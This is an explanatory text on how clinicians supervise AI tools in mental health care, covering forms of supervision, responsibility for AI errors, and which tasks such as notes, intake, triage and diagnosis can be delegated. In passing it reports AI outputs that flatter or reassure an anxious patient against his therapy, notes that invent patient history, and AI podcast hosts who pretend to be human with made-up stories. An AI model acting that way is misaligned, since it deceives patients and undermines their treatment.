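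In mental health care, supervising software often means being responsible for the care it is used in. Where a language model serves as therapy, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the human in the loop as a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors its effectiveness and manages adverse events, much as a doctor does with a drug that patients take at home. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* likewise asks that the clinician keep ultimate authority and responsibility for clinical decisions. *Positive psychology 4.0* combines this meaning with checking the software's output, since its human experts remain responsible for the client's welfare and also validate AI-generated insights before clinical use.

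Because "human in the loop" is ambiguous, people can agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what it requires in practice. If Ferris read a weekly summary of Colin's conversations, Kabrel and colleagues would say there was a human in the loop, but Scult and colleagues would not. A clinic that finds the phrase in a vendor's brochure still has to ask who reads what and when.

The timing of review can be unclear even when a clinician checks every response. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, describes Therabot's human-in-the-loop approach as the most rigorous it found, because clinicians supervised all the chatbot's responses. But the *prospective clinical feasibility study* explains that staff contacted patients after an inappropriate response or an immediate safety concern, so they were not approving replies in advance. The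 same study describes Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. If patients see a reply immediately, they could act on a mistake, such as by taking the wrong pill, before the physician rates it.

### Five forms of supervision

It is more useful to classify supervision by what the clinician sees and when, because this determines which harms they can still prevent.

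| Form | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Every output | Before anyone uses it or the patient receives it | Any harm from an error the clinician notices |
| Live presence | The whole exchange | As it happens | Further harm in the same exchange, by correcting or stopping it |
| Retrospective review | Transcripts, either all of them or a selection | Minutes to weeks afterwards | Repeated errors and harm that builds up slowly |
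| Monitoring by exception | Conversations that software flags, plus a sample | Soon after a flag; later for the sample | Further harm in flagged cases, and faults that recur across patients |
| Prescription without monitoring | Whatever the patient reports | At the next appointment, if there is one | Use by unsuitable patients, and continued use once a problem comes to light |

Prior approval by a clinician works well for written drafts, such as a progress note or a reply to a patient's message, but poorly for conversation, because the patient has to wait while the clinician approves each answer.

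The scoping review includes two examples of live presence. In ExpandXR, therapists watch AI characters' behaviour throughout an exposure exercise, in which a patient faces something they fear, and can adjust the intensity or end the scenario. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time. Human moderators for the chatbots Clare and Emohaa monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content, which is closer to monitoring by exception. Most of the other studies in the review reported no human monitoring during chatbot use. Rejoyn, the depression app with no portal for the prescriber, is an example of prescription without monitoring.

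The choice of supervision method matters when Colin asks the chatbot on Thursday evening whether he should check his emails properly at month-end, and it is about to agree. With prior approval, Ferris would catch the reply, but Colin might not get an answer until Friday afternoon, after he had rechecked everything. Live presence would work only if she were online that evening. If she reviewed the transcript before Tuesday's session, she could set the experiment again, but Colin would have missed the chance to do it this month-end.

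Monitoring by exception could easily miss the exchange. Colin hasn't mentioned harming himself, so a filter for danger has nothing to flag. A clinician would see the conversation only if it was sampled for review or if the software also scored the quality of replies. With no monitoring, Ferris would depend on Colin to mention it, and Colin has little reason to do so if he thinks the advice was good.

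But if Colin wrote that he had taken an overdose, a review on Tuesday would come far too late, and an automatic alert that reached someone on duty could save his life. A service may therefore need several forms of supervision at once. When Limbic Care, another chatbot in the scoping review, was used as part of group CBT in the NHS, clinicians supervised its use and conversations were constantly monitored for harmful responses.

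### Should the clinician answer for the tool's errors?

If the chatbot's advice makes Colin's checking worse, someone owes him an explanation. Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, write that clinicians can delegate tasks to AI but not clinical responsibility. Supervisors of trainees already work on this principle. Zornes and Sheafer, in *Ethical and Effective Clinical Supervision*, describe the supervisor as a teacher who is also ultimately responsible for the patient's wellbeing, including in sessions the supervisor never watched.

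But it is normally fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known what was happening. Writers at the University of York, discussing AI for the treatment of sepsis, argue that AI weakens both conditions and so leaves a gap in moral responsibility. Ferris didn't write the chatbot's reply, couldn't have predicted its wording and may not know that the vendor changed the model on Monday. If clinicians must answer for tasks they delegate to software they can't control, they are in an unfair position.

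Elish (2016) gave this position its name in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which analyses several high-profile accidents in automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technological system. In aviation, for example, automation took over more and more of the flying while people kept blaming pilots for accidents.

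*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that responsibility for the safety of medical AI is shifting from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, her patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrules it, she has to document and defend her decision, and she faces liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

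An essay on AIhub extends Elish's idea to the time before anything goes wrong. According to the essay, humans also do the continual corrective work that prevents most failures, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable. If Ferris spent part of every session undoing the chatbot's advice, her patients might do well, and the clinic might conclude from their scores that it could safely give her more patients.

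Clinicians sometimes have more control than this suggests. Ferris chose the chatbot, decided that it suited Colin and agreed to read his transcripts, so it is fair to hold her responsible for all three. Those choices don't make her responsible for an unannounced change to the model, and the same reasoning does little to justify blaming a therapist whose employer switched the tool on for everyone.

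Being answerable is also different from being to blame. Ferris can owe Colin an honest account of what happened, an apology and a repaired treatment plan even if she could not have prevented the reply. A patient needs one person who will do this, and shouldn't have to find out which company trained the model. In this sense, a clinician who delegates to software can stay answerable for it even when her control is limited. But the distinction protects clinicians only if employers, licensing boards and courts respect it, and in Elish's cases the blame went to the nearest human anyway.

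The most practical response is to divide the duties. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that it would be wrong to hold a clinician solely responsible when they can't, on their own, inspect the training data, modify updates or detect a gradual change in performance. It proposes that developers define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations handle procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response, and clinicians interpret the output for the individual patient. Cross and colleagues agree that accountability should extend to services, developers and regulators where therapists are short of time or lack the authority to challenge the AI.

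In Colin's case, the vendor should have tested whether the chatbot encourages anxious people to check things, and should have told the clinic about the new model. The clinic should have tried the chatbot before giving it to patients, set aside time for Ferris to read transcripts and provided a way to report faults. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* also recommends ongoing audits of accuracy and changes in performance, which only the vendor or the clinic could realistically carry out. Ferris is responsible for deciding whether the tool suits Colin, reading what she agreed to read and correcting the treatment.

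When enough people share responsibility for a decision, nobody seems accountable for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The vendor could say the clinic configured the chatbot badly, the clinic could say Ferris had access to the transcripts, and Ferris could say she had no time to read them. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that institutions specify in advance who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information and with what authority to overrule them. Patients should also be able to find out who remains accountable.

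Putting those details in writing makes it much harder to blame a clinician for something outside their control, and gives the clinician grounds to refuse the role. *Beyond Automation* warns against assigning responsibility simply by adding a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway. If Ferris's clinic asked her to sign as supervisor for 20 chatbot users and offered her no reading time, she should ask for the time or for fewer users, and decline to sign if she got neither.

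## Which tasks a clinician can delegate

Delegation means giving a task to a person or a tool while remaining answerable for how it is done. Before Ferris agrees to supervise a tool, she needs to know exactly what the clinic wants it to do. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* makes this its first step. It also warns clinicians about liability for negligent delegation, which roughly means handing over a task they should have known the tool couldn't do. Ferris can delegate the prompts for Colin's thought record to the chatbot and choose his next experiment herself, even if he brings up both in the same chat.

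### Five criteria

Five questions help to decide whether a task is suitable.

- How bad would an error be? A wrong appointment time wastes an hour, while a missed suicide plan can cost a life.
- Can anyone undo it? Ferris can correct a note tomorrow morning, but the correction is worth much less once an insurer or a court has read the original.
- Can a clinician check the result faster than she could do the work? Ferris can read a one-page summary in a minute or two. To check a judgement that Colin is in no danger, she would have to interview him, which is the task itself.
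- How soon would an error show? A double booking comes to light when two patients arrive together. A wrong diagnosis can stay in the record for years.
- Does the task need knowledge of this patient that the tool lacks?

A task doesn't have to do well on all five criteria to be delegated. A clinic can let software draft a letter about a dangerous medicine if a clinician reliably catches mistakes before the letter is sent. But if errors are serious, permanent and slow to appear, and checking takes as long as doing the work, delegation saves no time and adds risk.

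One task can also involve several jobs. "Symptom tracking" includes collecting a patient's answers, adding them up and deciding what the total means. Software can usually do the first two, but most problems arise in interpreting the total.

### What researchers have tested

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. In 37, researchers used invented cases or simulations, and in 22 they ran the models on existing records. Only 7 were prospective, meaning researchers collected data while people used the model.

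| Task group | Studies | Prospective | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and diagnosis | 29 | 2 | Low |
| Clinical decision support, such as choosing a treatment | 14 | 1 | Low |
| Treatment support, such as CBT exercises | 10 | 4 | Low |
| Documentation and monitoring | 6 | 0 | Moderate |
| Patient education | 4 | 0 | Low |
| Patient engagement, including crisis conversations | 3 | 0 | Low |

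Only four of the seven prospective studies used a model to screen or support people. The other three concerned training for professionals.

Documentation and monitoring got the best rating because the results were more consistent, although none of the six studies followed a clinic using the software. The reviewers concluded that models did best on structured tasks with a clear input and output, and that the evidence did not justify routine unsupervised use.

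The review excluded models adapted or built for mental health, and many of its results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have since replaced several times. Current models may well do better, but the review can't show by how much, or whether a product like Colin's chatbot would do better or worse.

### Scheduling and billing

If software books Colin for a Tuesday when Ferris is away, the error is small, someone will notice it by Tuesday, and a receptionist can correct it. The software needs Ferris's calendar but doesn't need any information about Colin's worry. The review has no separate group for scheduling or billing, so only the criteria support delegating them.

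Administrative messages need care because patients put clinical information in them. A message like "please cancel everything, I won't be needing it" could mean that the patient has a new job or plans to die, so a person should read any cancellation that ends treatment.

Billing errors repeat and are slow to surface. US insurers pay for therapy by session length, and a fifty-minute session falls in the 38 to 52 minute band. Software that billed for the next band up would overcharge for every session Ferris holds, perhaps until an auditor noticed two years later. Checking a few claims each month would catch the error much sooner.

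### Session notes

An AI scribe records a session, transcribes it and drafts the note. The clinician was in the session, so they are well placed to check the draft, and reading it takes less time than writing one.

Ratings of AI drafts depend on the measure researchers use. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reports with recordings of six simulated interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. One of the four authors works for the company that makes the software. The human reports scored 0.89 and the AI reports 0.55 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a report leaves things out or adds things nobody said. The gap in plain accuracy was narrower, with 0.94 for the human reports and 0.78 for the AI reports. But raters marked only about a quarter of the items as present on average, so a nearly blank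 report would also have looked fairly accurate.

Some of the errors could have changed a patient's care. One simulated patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the software transcribed only three of the five letters, so the transcript suggested an impairment he didn't have. Elsewhere it wrote "hypothermia" for "hypertonia". The study used six interviews in German, summarised by GPT-4, so it can't give an error rate for today's products.

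In *TN-Eval* (2025), by contrast, therapists from a large US behavioural health network preferred AI-written notes to human ones. Both results can hold because a note can read well and still be inaccurate. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated AI notes highly for clarity and usefulness and somewhat lower for thoroughness and accuracy. *TN-Eval* recommends using AI notes only as a first draft for the therapist.

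Omissions are the most common error in AI-drafted notes in general medicine. In *One note in three* (2026), researchers played 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. In another study, physicians checked 356 of their own AI drafts and reported accidental omissions in 18%. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing on the page looks wrong. Ferris will probably notice that the draft doesn't mention Colin's drinking if she reads it straight after he leaves, but she may miss it if she reads it at six in the evening, after seeing seven patients.

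The same paper describes a vendor's comparison of 385 consultations, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes and clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the reviewer raised many false alarms. The difference matters for safety claims that rest on clinicians' own checks. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as they examined every note before submitting it, but the evidence came from their own audits of random notes.

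Invented patient history is a rarer error in AI-generated notes, and it can do more damage. *The hidden risks of AI generated progress notes in psychotherapy* (KevinMD, 2026), an opinion piece, mentions a reported case in which a note falsely recorded childhood sexual abuse. The account is second-hand, but it shows why errors in notes are hard to undo. Other clinicians may base treatment on the false entry, and a lawyer may find it in a custody dispute.

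Rewriting a finished note for the patient to read is a separate task with different errors. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports misinterpreted clinical statements, wrong attributions, distorted content, and mistakes with abbreviations and sentence structure. The researchers found no omissions, perhaps because a short note gives the model less to leave out than an hour of talk. A clinician who checks these versions only for missing facts could therefore miss the errors the study found.

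Writing a note may also help a clinician think. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes written with an AI scribe recorded more psychiatric symptoms than the others. But visits with an AI scribe had 17% lower odds of a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription than visits without a scribe in the same period (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). There was no such difference for visits with a human scribe.

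Doctors may pay less attention to symptoms they haven't written down themselves, or the software may record passing remarks that never needed treatment. The researchers worked from past records, so they could not tell which explanation was right or whether any patient was worse off. Ferris can guard against the first possibility by writing two lines about her impression of the session before she opens the draft.

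### Intake and triage

Intake means collecting information before a patient's first assessment, and triage means deciding how urgently the patient needs care and what kind. Under a California rule on telephone calls, an unlicensed worker may ask the intake questions but may not use the answers to assess the patient or decide when they need to see a professional (Healthcare Brew, 2025). The same limit makes sense for software.

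*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) is a large study of Limbic Access, an intake chatbot on the websites of nine NHS talking-therapy services in England. The study examined only the chatbot's use for collecting information. Some of the paper's authors developed and sell the chatbot.

The chatbot first checks that the patient's age and address make them eligible, then takes the details needed for a referral. Patients can stop there, but about 97% went on to describe their problem in their own words and fill in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and other questionnaires. The service used the answers to decide how long an assessment to book. A clinician still led the assessment and could read the answers beforehand.

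The study covered 64,862 patients, of whom 21,568 came through the chatbot and the rest by telephone, web form or a doctor's referral.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
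| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

Rollwage and colleagues put the time saved at 12.7 minutes per assessment, or roughly 4,500 hours across all the chatbot's patients. The saving is believable because the clinician started with answers she would otherwise have had to ask for.

The recovery figures are much harder to attribute to the chatbot. Patients were not randomly assigned to a route, and those who used the chatbot had slightly milder problems. The researchers adjusted for the level of treatment each patient received, but they had no details of age, sex or ethnicity for the comparison group. They acknowledge that people who chose the chatbot may have been more motivated.

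In the study's own data, 46.9% of chatbot users who declined the clinical questions recovered, although clinicians had no extra information about them. This figure is rough because only 153 of these patients finished treatment, but it is still far above the 27.4% recovery rate for other routes. Something besides the clinical information probably accounts for most of the gap.

Rollwage and colleagues reply that a separate study found higher recovery across whole services that used the chatbot than in matched services without it, which selection among patients would not explain. That supports some benefit, but it doesn't show that an intake form can double recovery. Kabrel and colleagues should have included this caution when they listed increased recovery among the chatbot's outcomes.

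### The dispute over Kaiser Permanente's triage

In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) complained to state and federal regulators about Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and care provider. NUHW (2026) alleges that in Northern California Kaiser uses an online questionnaire, the E-Visit, to decide what care people with anxiety or depression get, with no licensed clinician involved.

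The questionnaire uses all seven items of the GAD-7 and eight of the nine from the PHQ-9, omitting the ninth, on suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Researchers use an eight-item version in surveys where nobody could respond if a person reported such thoughts, but a service that directs people to care ought to be able to respond. The E-Visit's opening page tells people with thoughts of harming themselves to call their local clinic, so the service relies on them to read and follow that instruction.

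The union's evidence is four test runs between April and June 2026. Answers in the mild and moderate ranges both led to virtual therapy with an outside company. Answers in the minimal range led to stress-management support, self-care apps and health classes, with the option of contacting a clinic. The highest possible scores on both questionnaires led to a choice between virtual therapy with another company and a Kaiser therapist, with no indication of how soon. Each recommendation appeared within seconds, which the union takes as proof that no clinician had looked at the answers.

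Kaiser rejects the accusation. It said the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity", according to the Los Angeles Times. The union quotes an article on Kaiser's website, which says a health care professional reviews a member's E-Visit answers and replies within four hours.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A fixed rule that turns scores into referrals isn't AI in the usual sense, so Kaiser's statement could be true even if software decided where patients went. A professional might also read the answers after the patient has seen the recommendation, which four test runs can't rule out. NUHW offers no evidence of what happened to patients afterwards.

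The union has its own interests. It represents 2,400 mental health professionals at Kaiser in the region, according to KQED, and Abridged's *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* reports that contract talks had gone on for more than a year. Licensed clinicians used to do this triage in 10- to 15-minute phone calls. The union had already complained, in NUHW (2025), that clerical staff had taken over the calls. Kaiser Permanente had earlier declined to take part in a state Assembly hearing because of the union's role in it. The state regulator is investigating and has published no findings.

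Whoever is right, the case shows how triage differs from intake. The English chatbot and the E-Visit ask many of the same questions, but in England the answers went to a clinician who was about to assess the patient. If the union is right, the E-Visit's answers led to a referral without a clinician reviewing them first, so a severely depressed person who was referred wrongly could wait two weeks before any clinician noticed. Someone sent to an app might never see a clinician.

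TechNet, a technology trade group, objects that requiring a clinician creates a "bottleneck" for tools that help patients reach care faster. The concern is valid where clinicians are scarce, but the review can be quick. Kabrel and colleagues suggest that a care coordinator or doctor read a flagged report and decide what happens next. This would take minutes and would catch the patient who scored the maximum.

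### Symptom tracking

Software can send Colin the GAD-7 before each session, add up the seven item scores and graph the results. It will make fewer mistakes than a tired clinician, and Ferris can quickly check the total.

The clinician still needs to interpret the graph. If Colin's score falls from 14 to 9 in a month, the change is large enough to count as reliable. He may be improving because he has stopped rereading his emails, or he may have persuaded a colleague to send the difficult ones for him. Ferris would welcome the first and treat the second as a setback, but the score alone can't distinguish them. The suicide item on the PHQ-9 needs its own alert to a person, whatever the total score.

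Some researchers have tried to detect symptoms in ordinary writing instead. In one study reviewed by Leung and colleagues, a model rated the mood of people's brief written answers, and its ratings predicted whether their depression would soon get worse. In another, a model scored the records of patients taking clozapine, an antipsychotic, and its scores tracked their improvement. These methods might pick up a bad week that a questionnaire misses. Ferris would find them harder to check than a questionnaire total, because she would have to read the writing herself.

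### Psychoeducation

Psychoeducation means teaching patients about their condition and its treatment. Most of it is the same for everyone. Explaining why checking keeps worry going takes little knowledge of Colin, so Ferris can approve a text once and use it for years.

AI-generated answers to mental health questions are often good. In the review, psychiatrists and psychologists rated GPT-4's answers to questions about psychosis as accurate and clear. In another study, several models scored higher overall than human therapists when answering questions on a counselling forum, but 7% to 14% of the models' answers contained unauthorized medical advice.

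When a clinician delegates general medication questions to a chatbot, the likely error is that it goes on to give personal medical advice. Suppose a patient named Colin asks what beta blockers do, which is a general question. He then asks whether he could take one of his wife's before the month-end payroll run. A safe answer depends on his asthma, which the chatbot may not know about. The chatbot should answer the first question and refer him to his doctor for the second.

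### Homework practice

A poor reply during homework rarely does lasting harm on its own, and Ferris can review the week's conversations before the next session. The task requires some knowledge of Colin, but she can supply most of it by telling the tool what the experiment is and that he should not get reassurance. Such practice could be safe to delegate and still not improve outcomes.

In CBT exercises, the tool's main fault is likely to be excessive positivity. When researchers had models write CBT-style dialogue from therapy transcripts, the replies were more positive than those of human therapists. In simulated sessions, human CBT therapists outperformed GPT-3.5 across several skills. Narrower exercises leave less room for excessive positivity. For example, the prompt "What did you predict, and what happened?" is useful even if the program has no understanding of the exercise.

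The risk is greater if practice turns into treatment. Suppose Colin finishes his thought record in five minutes and spends the next hour telling the chatbot about his father. Ferris never delegated that conversation, and she may not have time to read it. She can ask the vendor to make the session end when the exercise is complete.

### Treatment planning

A clinician can reasonably delegate drafting a treatment plan, because a model can list options in seconds and a clinician who knows the patient can rule out the bad ones almost as quickly. The clinician should still choose the treatment, because the choice depends heavily on the patient and the effects of a poor one may take weeks to appear.

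In the review's examples, GPT-4 often chose suitable antidepressants for invented patients, but many of its evaluations also included poor or contraindicated ones. Giving a model the treatment guidelines for bipolar disorder improved its choices considerably, but it still chose some inappropriate treatments. No model performed consistently acceptably on exercises that involved responding to a case as a therapist.

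A draft can also be sensible in general but wrong for Colin. A model might suggest that he ask his manager for lighter duties at month-end, which would help many anxious employees, but Ferris knows he would use the arrangement to avoid what he is practising. She would catch this if she had thought about his plan before reading the draft, but might miss it if she relied on the draft instead.

### Diagnosis

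Colin's checking could be a symptom of generalised anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and his GAD-7 score fits either. To tell them apart, Ferris has to ask what Colin fears would happen if he didn't check, whether the checks follow rules and whether he also checks at home.

Models have outperformed human comparators at diagnosing OCD from written case descriptions. But the person who writes a case description has already picked out the facts that matter, which is much of the work of diagnosis. Models have been weaker on disorders whose diagnosis depends on timing, such as acute stress disorder and depression around childbirth.

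Leung and colleagues pooled the few comparable results for depression, anxiety, trauma-related problems and suicidality. GPT-4 identified 83% of people who had a problem (a sensitivity of 0.83) and correctly cleared 77% of those who did not (a specificity of 0.77).

Suppose a clinic used the tool to screen 1,000 people, 100 of whom had a problem. It would find 83 of those 100 and miss 17. It would also flag 207 of the 900 people without a problem, so fewer than three in ten of the people it flagged would need treatment.

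Even that estimate for GPT-4 is too precise, because it rests on four results that varied widely. The reviewers would expect sensitivity in a new setting to fall anywhere from 0.02 to 1.00, so a clinic that adopted the model on this evidence could not predict whether the model would detect nearly all cases or almost none.

A diagnostic error can change a patient's treatment, insurance and how they see themselves, and it tends to stay in the record. A model can usefully prompt a clinician to consider OCD, but Ferris should interview Colin and reach a view before she reads the suggestion. *How to Establish Oversight* recommends recording how AI output influenced a decision, so that others can trace it.

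### Trauma work

In trauma-focused therapy, a patient may describe the worst event of their life in detail while the therapist adjusts the pace minute by minute. Some patients dissociate, losing touch with where they are. A therapist in the room sees the patient go blank, but a chatbot only stops receiving messages, as it would if the patient had stepped away for a few minutes.

The harm can be immediate, so reading the transcript the next day is too late to prevent it. The review has no separate group for trauma work, but it includes models that estimated the severity of post-traumatic stress from interviews with some success, and one that screened for it in women's accounts of childbirth and missed many cases. These models assessed finished accounts, which is a very different task from helping someone give one.

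Software can still do some of the work between sessions, such as reminding the patient to practise a calming exercise they have already learned with the therapist or to visit a place they chose together. A human should be present to guide the patient through processing the memory itself.

### Risk assessment

Assessing whether a patient is likely to harm themselves or someone else scores poorly on all five criteria. An error can be fatal and irreversible, the first sign of it may be a death, and the assessment depends on what the patient has survived before and what has changed this week. A clinician can check a finding of low risk only by repeating the assessment.

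In the studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed, some models overestimated suicide risk and others underestimated it, and the models had difficulty distinguishing intermediate levels of risk. A clinician can treat an alert from software that detects alarming messages as an extra reason to call a patient, but should never decide against calling because there was no alert.

### What clinicians would hand over

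Clinicians set roughly the same limits on delegation. For *Balancing risks and benefits*, Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 mental health workers, mostly in Australia, and asked them to rate their agreement with statements about chatbots from 1 to 4.

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Reminding clients of homework will be helpful | 3.87 |
| Chatbots will support early intervention and prevention | 3.05 |
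| Chatbots may give incorrect treatment recommendations | 2.96 |
| Chatbots may misdiagnose clients' problems | 2.82 |
| Intensive therapy from a chatbot between sessions is beneficial | 2.13 |

Many interviewees were enthusiastic about software that summarises case notes. Several accepted chatbots for onboarding and for worksheets that a therapist sets and oversees, though one worried that a chatbot might go along with a client's fantastical ideas. When asked whether the benefits in therapy outweighed the risks, interviewees gave an average rating of 2.46, almost exactly neutral, and their answers depended on the task and the patient.

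The survey had only 23 volunteers, including support workers and trainee psychologists. Many knew the interviewers, who had made the chatbot demonstration the volunteers watched. The score of 2.13 for intensive therapy was not statistically different from the midpoint, so it shows divided opinion more than rejection. It is also easier to agree that a task would be helpful than to delegate it and answer for the result.

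### A form of supervision for each task

| Task | What the tool can do | Defensible supervision | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and billing | Book, remind, draft claims | Retrospective review of a sample; a person reads cancellations that end treatment | Repeated overcharging, or a missed sign of danger in a routine message |
| Session notes | Draft the note | Prior approval on the same day by the clinician who held the session | Missing facts and invented history |
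| Intake | Collect history and questionnaires | A clinician reads the answers before or during the assessment | Problems the questions don't cover |
| Triage | Suggest urgency and type of care | Prior approval by a qualified person | A severely ill patient waits |
| Symptom tracking | Collect, score and chart answers | Immediate alert for the suicide item; a clinician reads the trend before each session | A lower score mistaken for recovery |
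| Psychoeducation | Explain a condition and its treatment | Prior approval of standard texts; monitoring by exception for generated answers | General information becomes personal medical advice |
| Homework practice | Prompt and remind about exercises the clinician set | Retrospective review before the next session, plus monitoring by exception | Reassurance that cancels the exercise |
| Treatment planning | List options and draft a plan | Prior approval by the treating clinician | A plausible plan that doesn't suit the patient |
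| Diagnosis | Suggest possibilities to consider | The clinician interviews the patient and forms a view before reading the suggestion | A wrong label that stays in the record |
| Trauma work | Remind the patient of skills practised in therapy | A therapist conducts all work on the memory; retrospective review of the reminders | An overwhelmed patient with nobody there |
| Risk assessment | Raise extra alerts | A clinician makes every assessment, whether or not there is an alert | False reassurance |

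## Approving each output before it is used

Prior approval is the only form of supervision that can stop an error before it does harm, and some laws require it. How well it protects Colin depends on how often Ferris notices a bad draft, and studies suggest that clinicians checking AI output miss many errors.

### From draft to release

Suppose the clinic adds a tool that drafts Ferris's replies to patients. On Wednesday Colin, a patient, writes that he sent three emails after reading each one once, and nobody complained. But he says the month-end file is different, and he asks Ferris to agree that he should check it properly. Approving the drafted reply then has four steps.

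1. The tool drafts a reply from Colin's message and whatever else the clinic has given it, such as his treatment plan.
2. Ferris reads Colin's message and compares the draft with it and with his treatment.
3. She edits the draft, or rejects it and writes her own.
4. She releases the reply, which goes out under her name.

The comparison is the easiest step to skip, but if Ferris reads only the draft, she can correct little beyond its tone and grammar. A draft might congratulate Colin on the three emails and add that extra care with the month-end file is understandable. She would see the problem only by comparing the draft with his experiment. She also has to open his homework entries to check a summary of them, and she needs the formulation to check a proposed exercise or plan.

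### How clinicians rate AI drafts

Internet-based CBT is well suited to this kind of approval because patients work through exercises online and a therapist supports them largely in writing. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, tested whether a model could write replies good enough to serve as drafts.

Three of the researchers wrote messages from invented patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Four Danish psychologists who had worked in a real online programme for the condition wrote replies, with at most 30 minutes for each. A language model got the same short description of the programme and wrote its own replies. The researchers used its first reply to each message, regardless of quality.

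The final test used five patient messages, each with one human and one AI reply. The 54 raters were 36 psychologists and 18 doctors, mostly from Denmark and Sweden, with an average of 12 years of clinical experience. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it.

| Quality | AI replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
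| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Adherence to the treatment programme | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant, and Lamm and colleagues thought even that too small to be meaningful.

The raters also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each reply. They were right about 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They often recognised the human replies by their informal or uneven writing. In a study of medical messages described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, participants instead identified 73% of the AI replies and only 50% of the human ones. Clinicians evidently can't rely on style to recognise AI text.

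Thirty of the raters added comments, which differed more between the AI and human replies than the scores did. They described the AI replies as polished and well structured but also generic, impersonal and sometimes too empathetic. Some of the advice challenged the patient too little and might have reinforced avoidance. The human replies were messier, but raters praised their concrete suggestions and balance of sympathy and challenge.

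To explain the mismatch, Lamm and colleagues suggest that a single 5-point rating may be too coarse to register these faults, or that people may comment mainly when something bothers them. The first possibility is worrying for prior approval, because if an experienced clinician can rate a reply four out of five and still find it too soft, a clinician in a hurry may well release it.

The study did not test approval itself. Nobody edited a draft or decided whether to send it, so the results can't show whether drafting saves time or whether therapists would catch errors. No patients took part, so the study did not measure patient outcomes, and the researchers did not assess safety separately. Each exchange ended after one reply, although models often do worse as a conversation gets longer. The human replies had been translated from Danish, which may have made them less polished, while the model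 wrote directly in English.

The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It was small enough to run on two graphics cards, so patient data could stay inside a hospital. Newer models would probably score at least as well, but they would not necessarily challenge patients more.

### What therapists do with drafts in practice

Talkspace, an American online therapy company, has used prior approval on a large scale. Its Talkcast tool turns the transcript of a therapy session into a short podcast for the client, in which two AI voices discuss what came up and suggest exercises. *The sound of engagement* (Peake, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's first five months. All four authors work for Talkspace.

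Therapists have to review each episode before the client can receive it. At first they got the script and the finished audio together and could only send the episode or withhold it. From 10 July 2025 they could edit the script before the software produced the audio. Between April and September 2025, therapists generated 39,982 episodes and sent 28,165, so they withheld 29.56%.

Peake and colleagues take this as a sign that therapists were filtering out clinical inaccuracies. Some surely were, but the figure doesn't measure how many. A third of the therapists' ratings of unsent episodes were "helpful", so inaccuracy was not the only reason episodes went unsent. Of 66 comments from therapists who rated an episode "not good", 26 were about episodes that failed to load, send or post, and 7 were about wrong or irrelevant content. An episode can also go unsent because the therapist never found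 time to listen to it.

Therapists also released episodes with faults. Clients who rated an episode "just okay" or "not good" left 243 comments. In 55, they complained that the AI hosts pretended to be human, for example by telling made-up personal stories, and in 21 they called the content inaccurate or irrelevant. Made-up stories are easy to spot in a script, so therapists may have noticed them and thought them harmless, or may have released the episodes without listening to the end.

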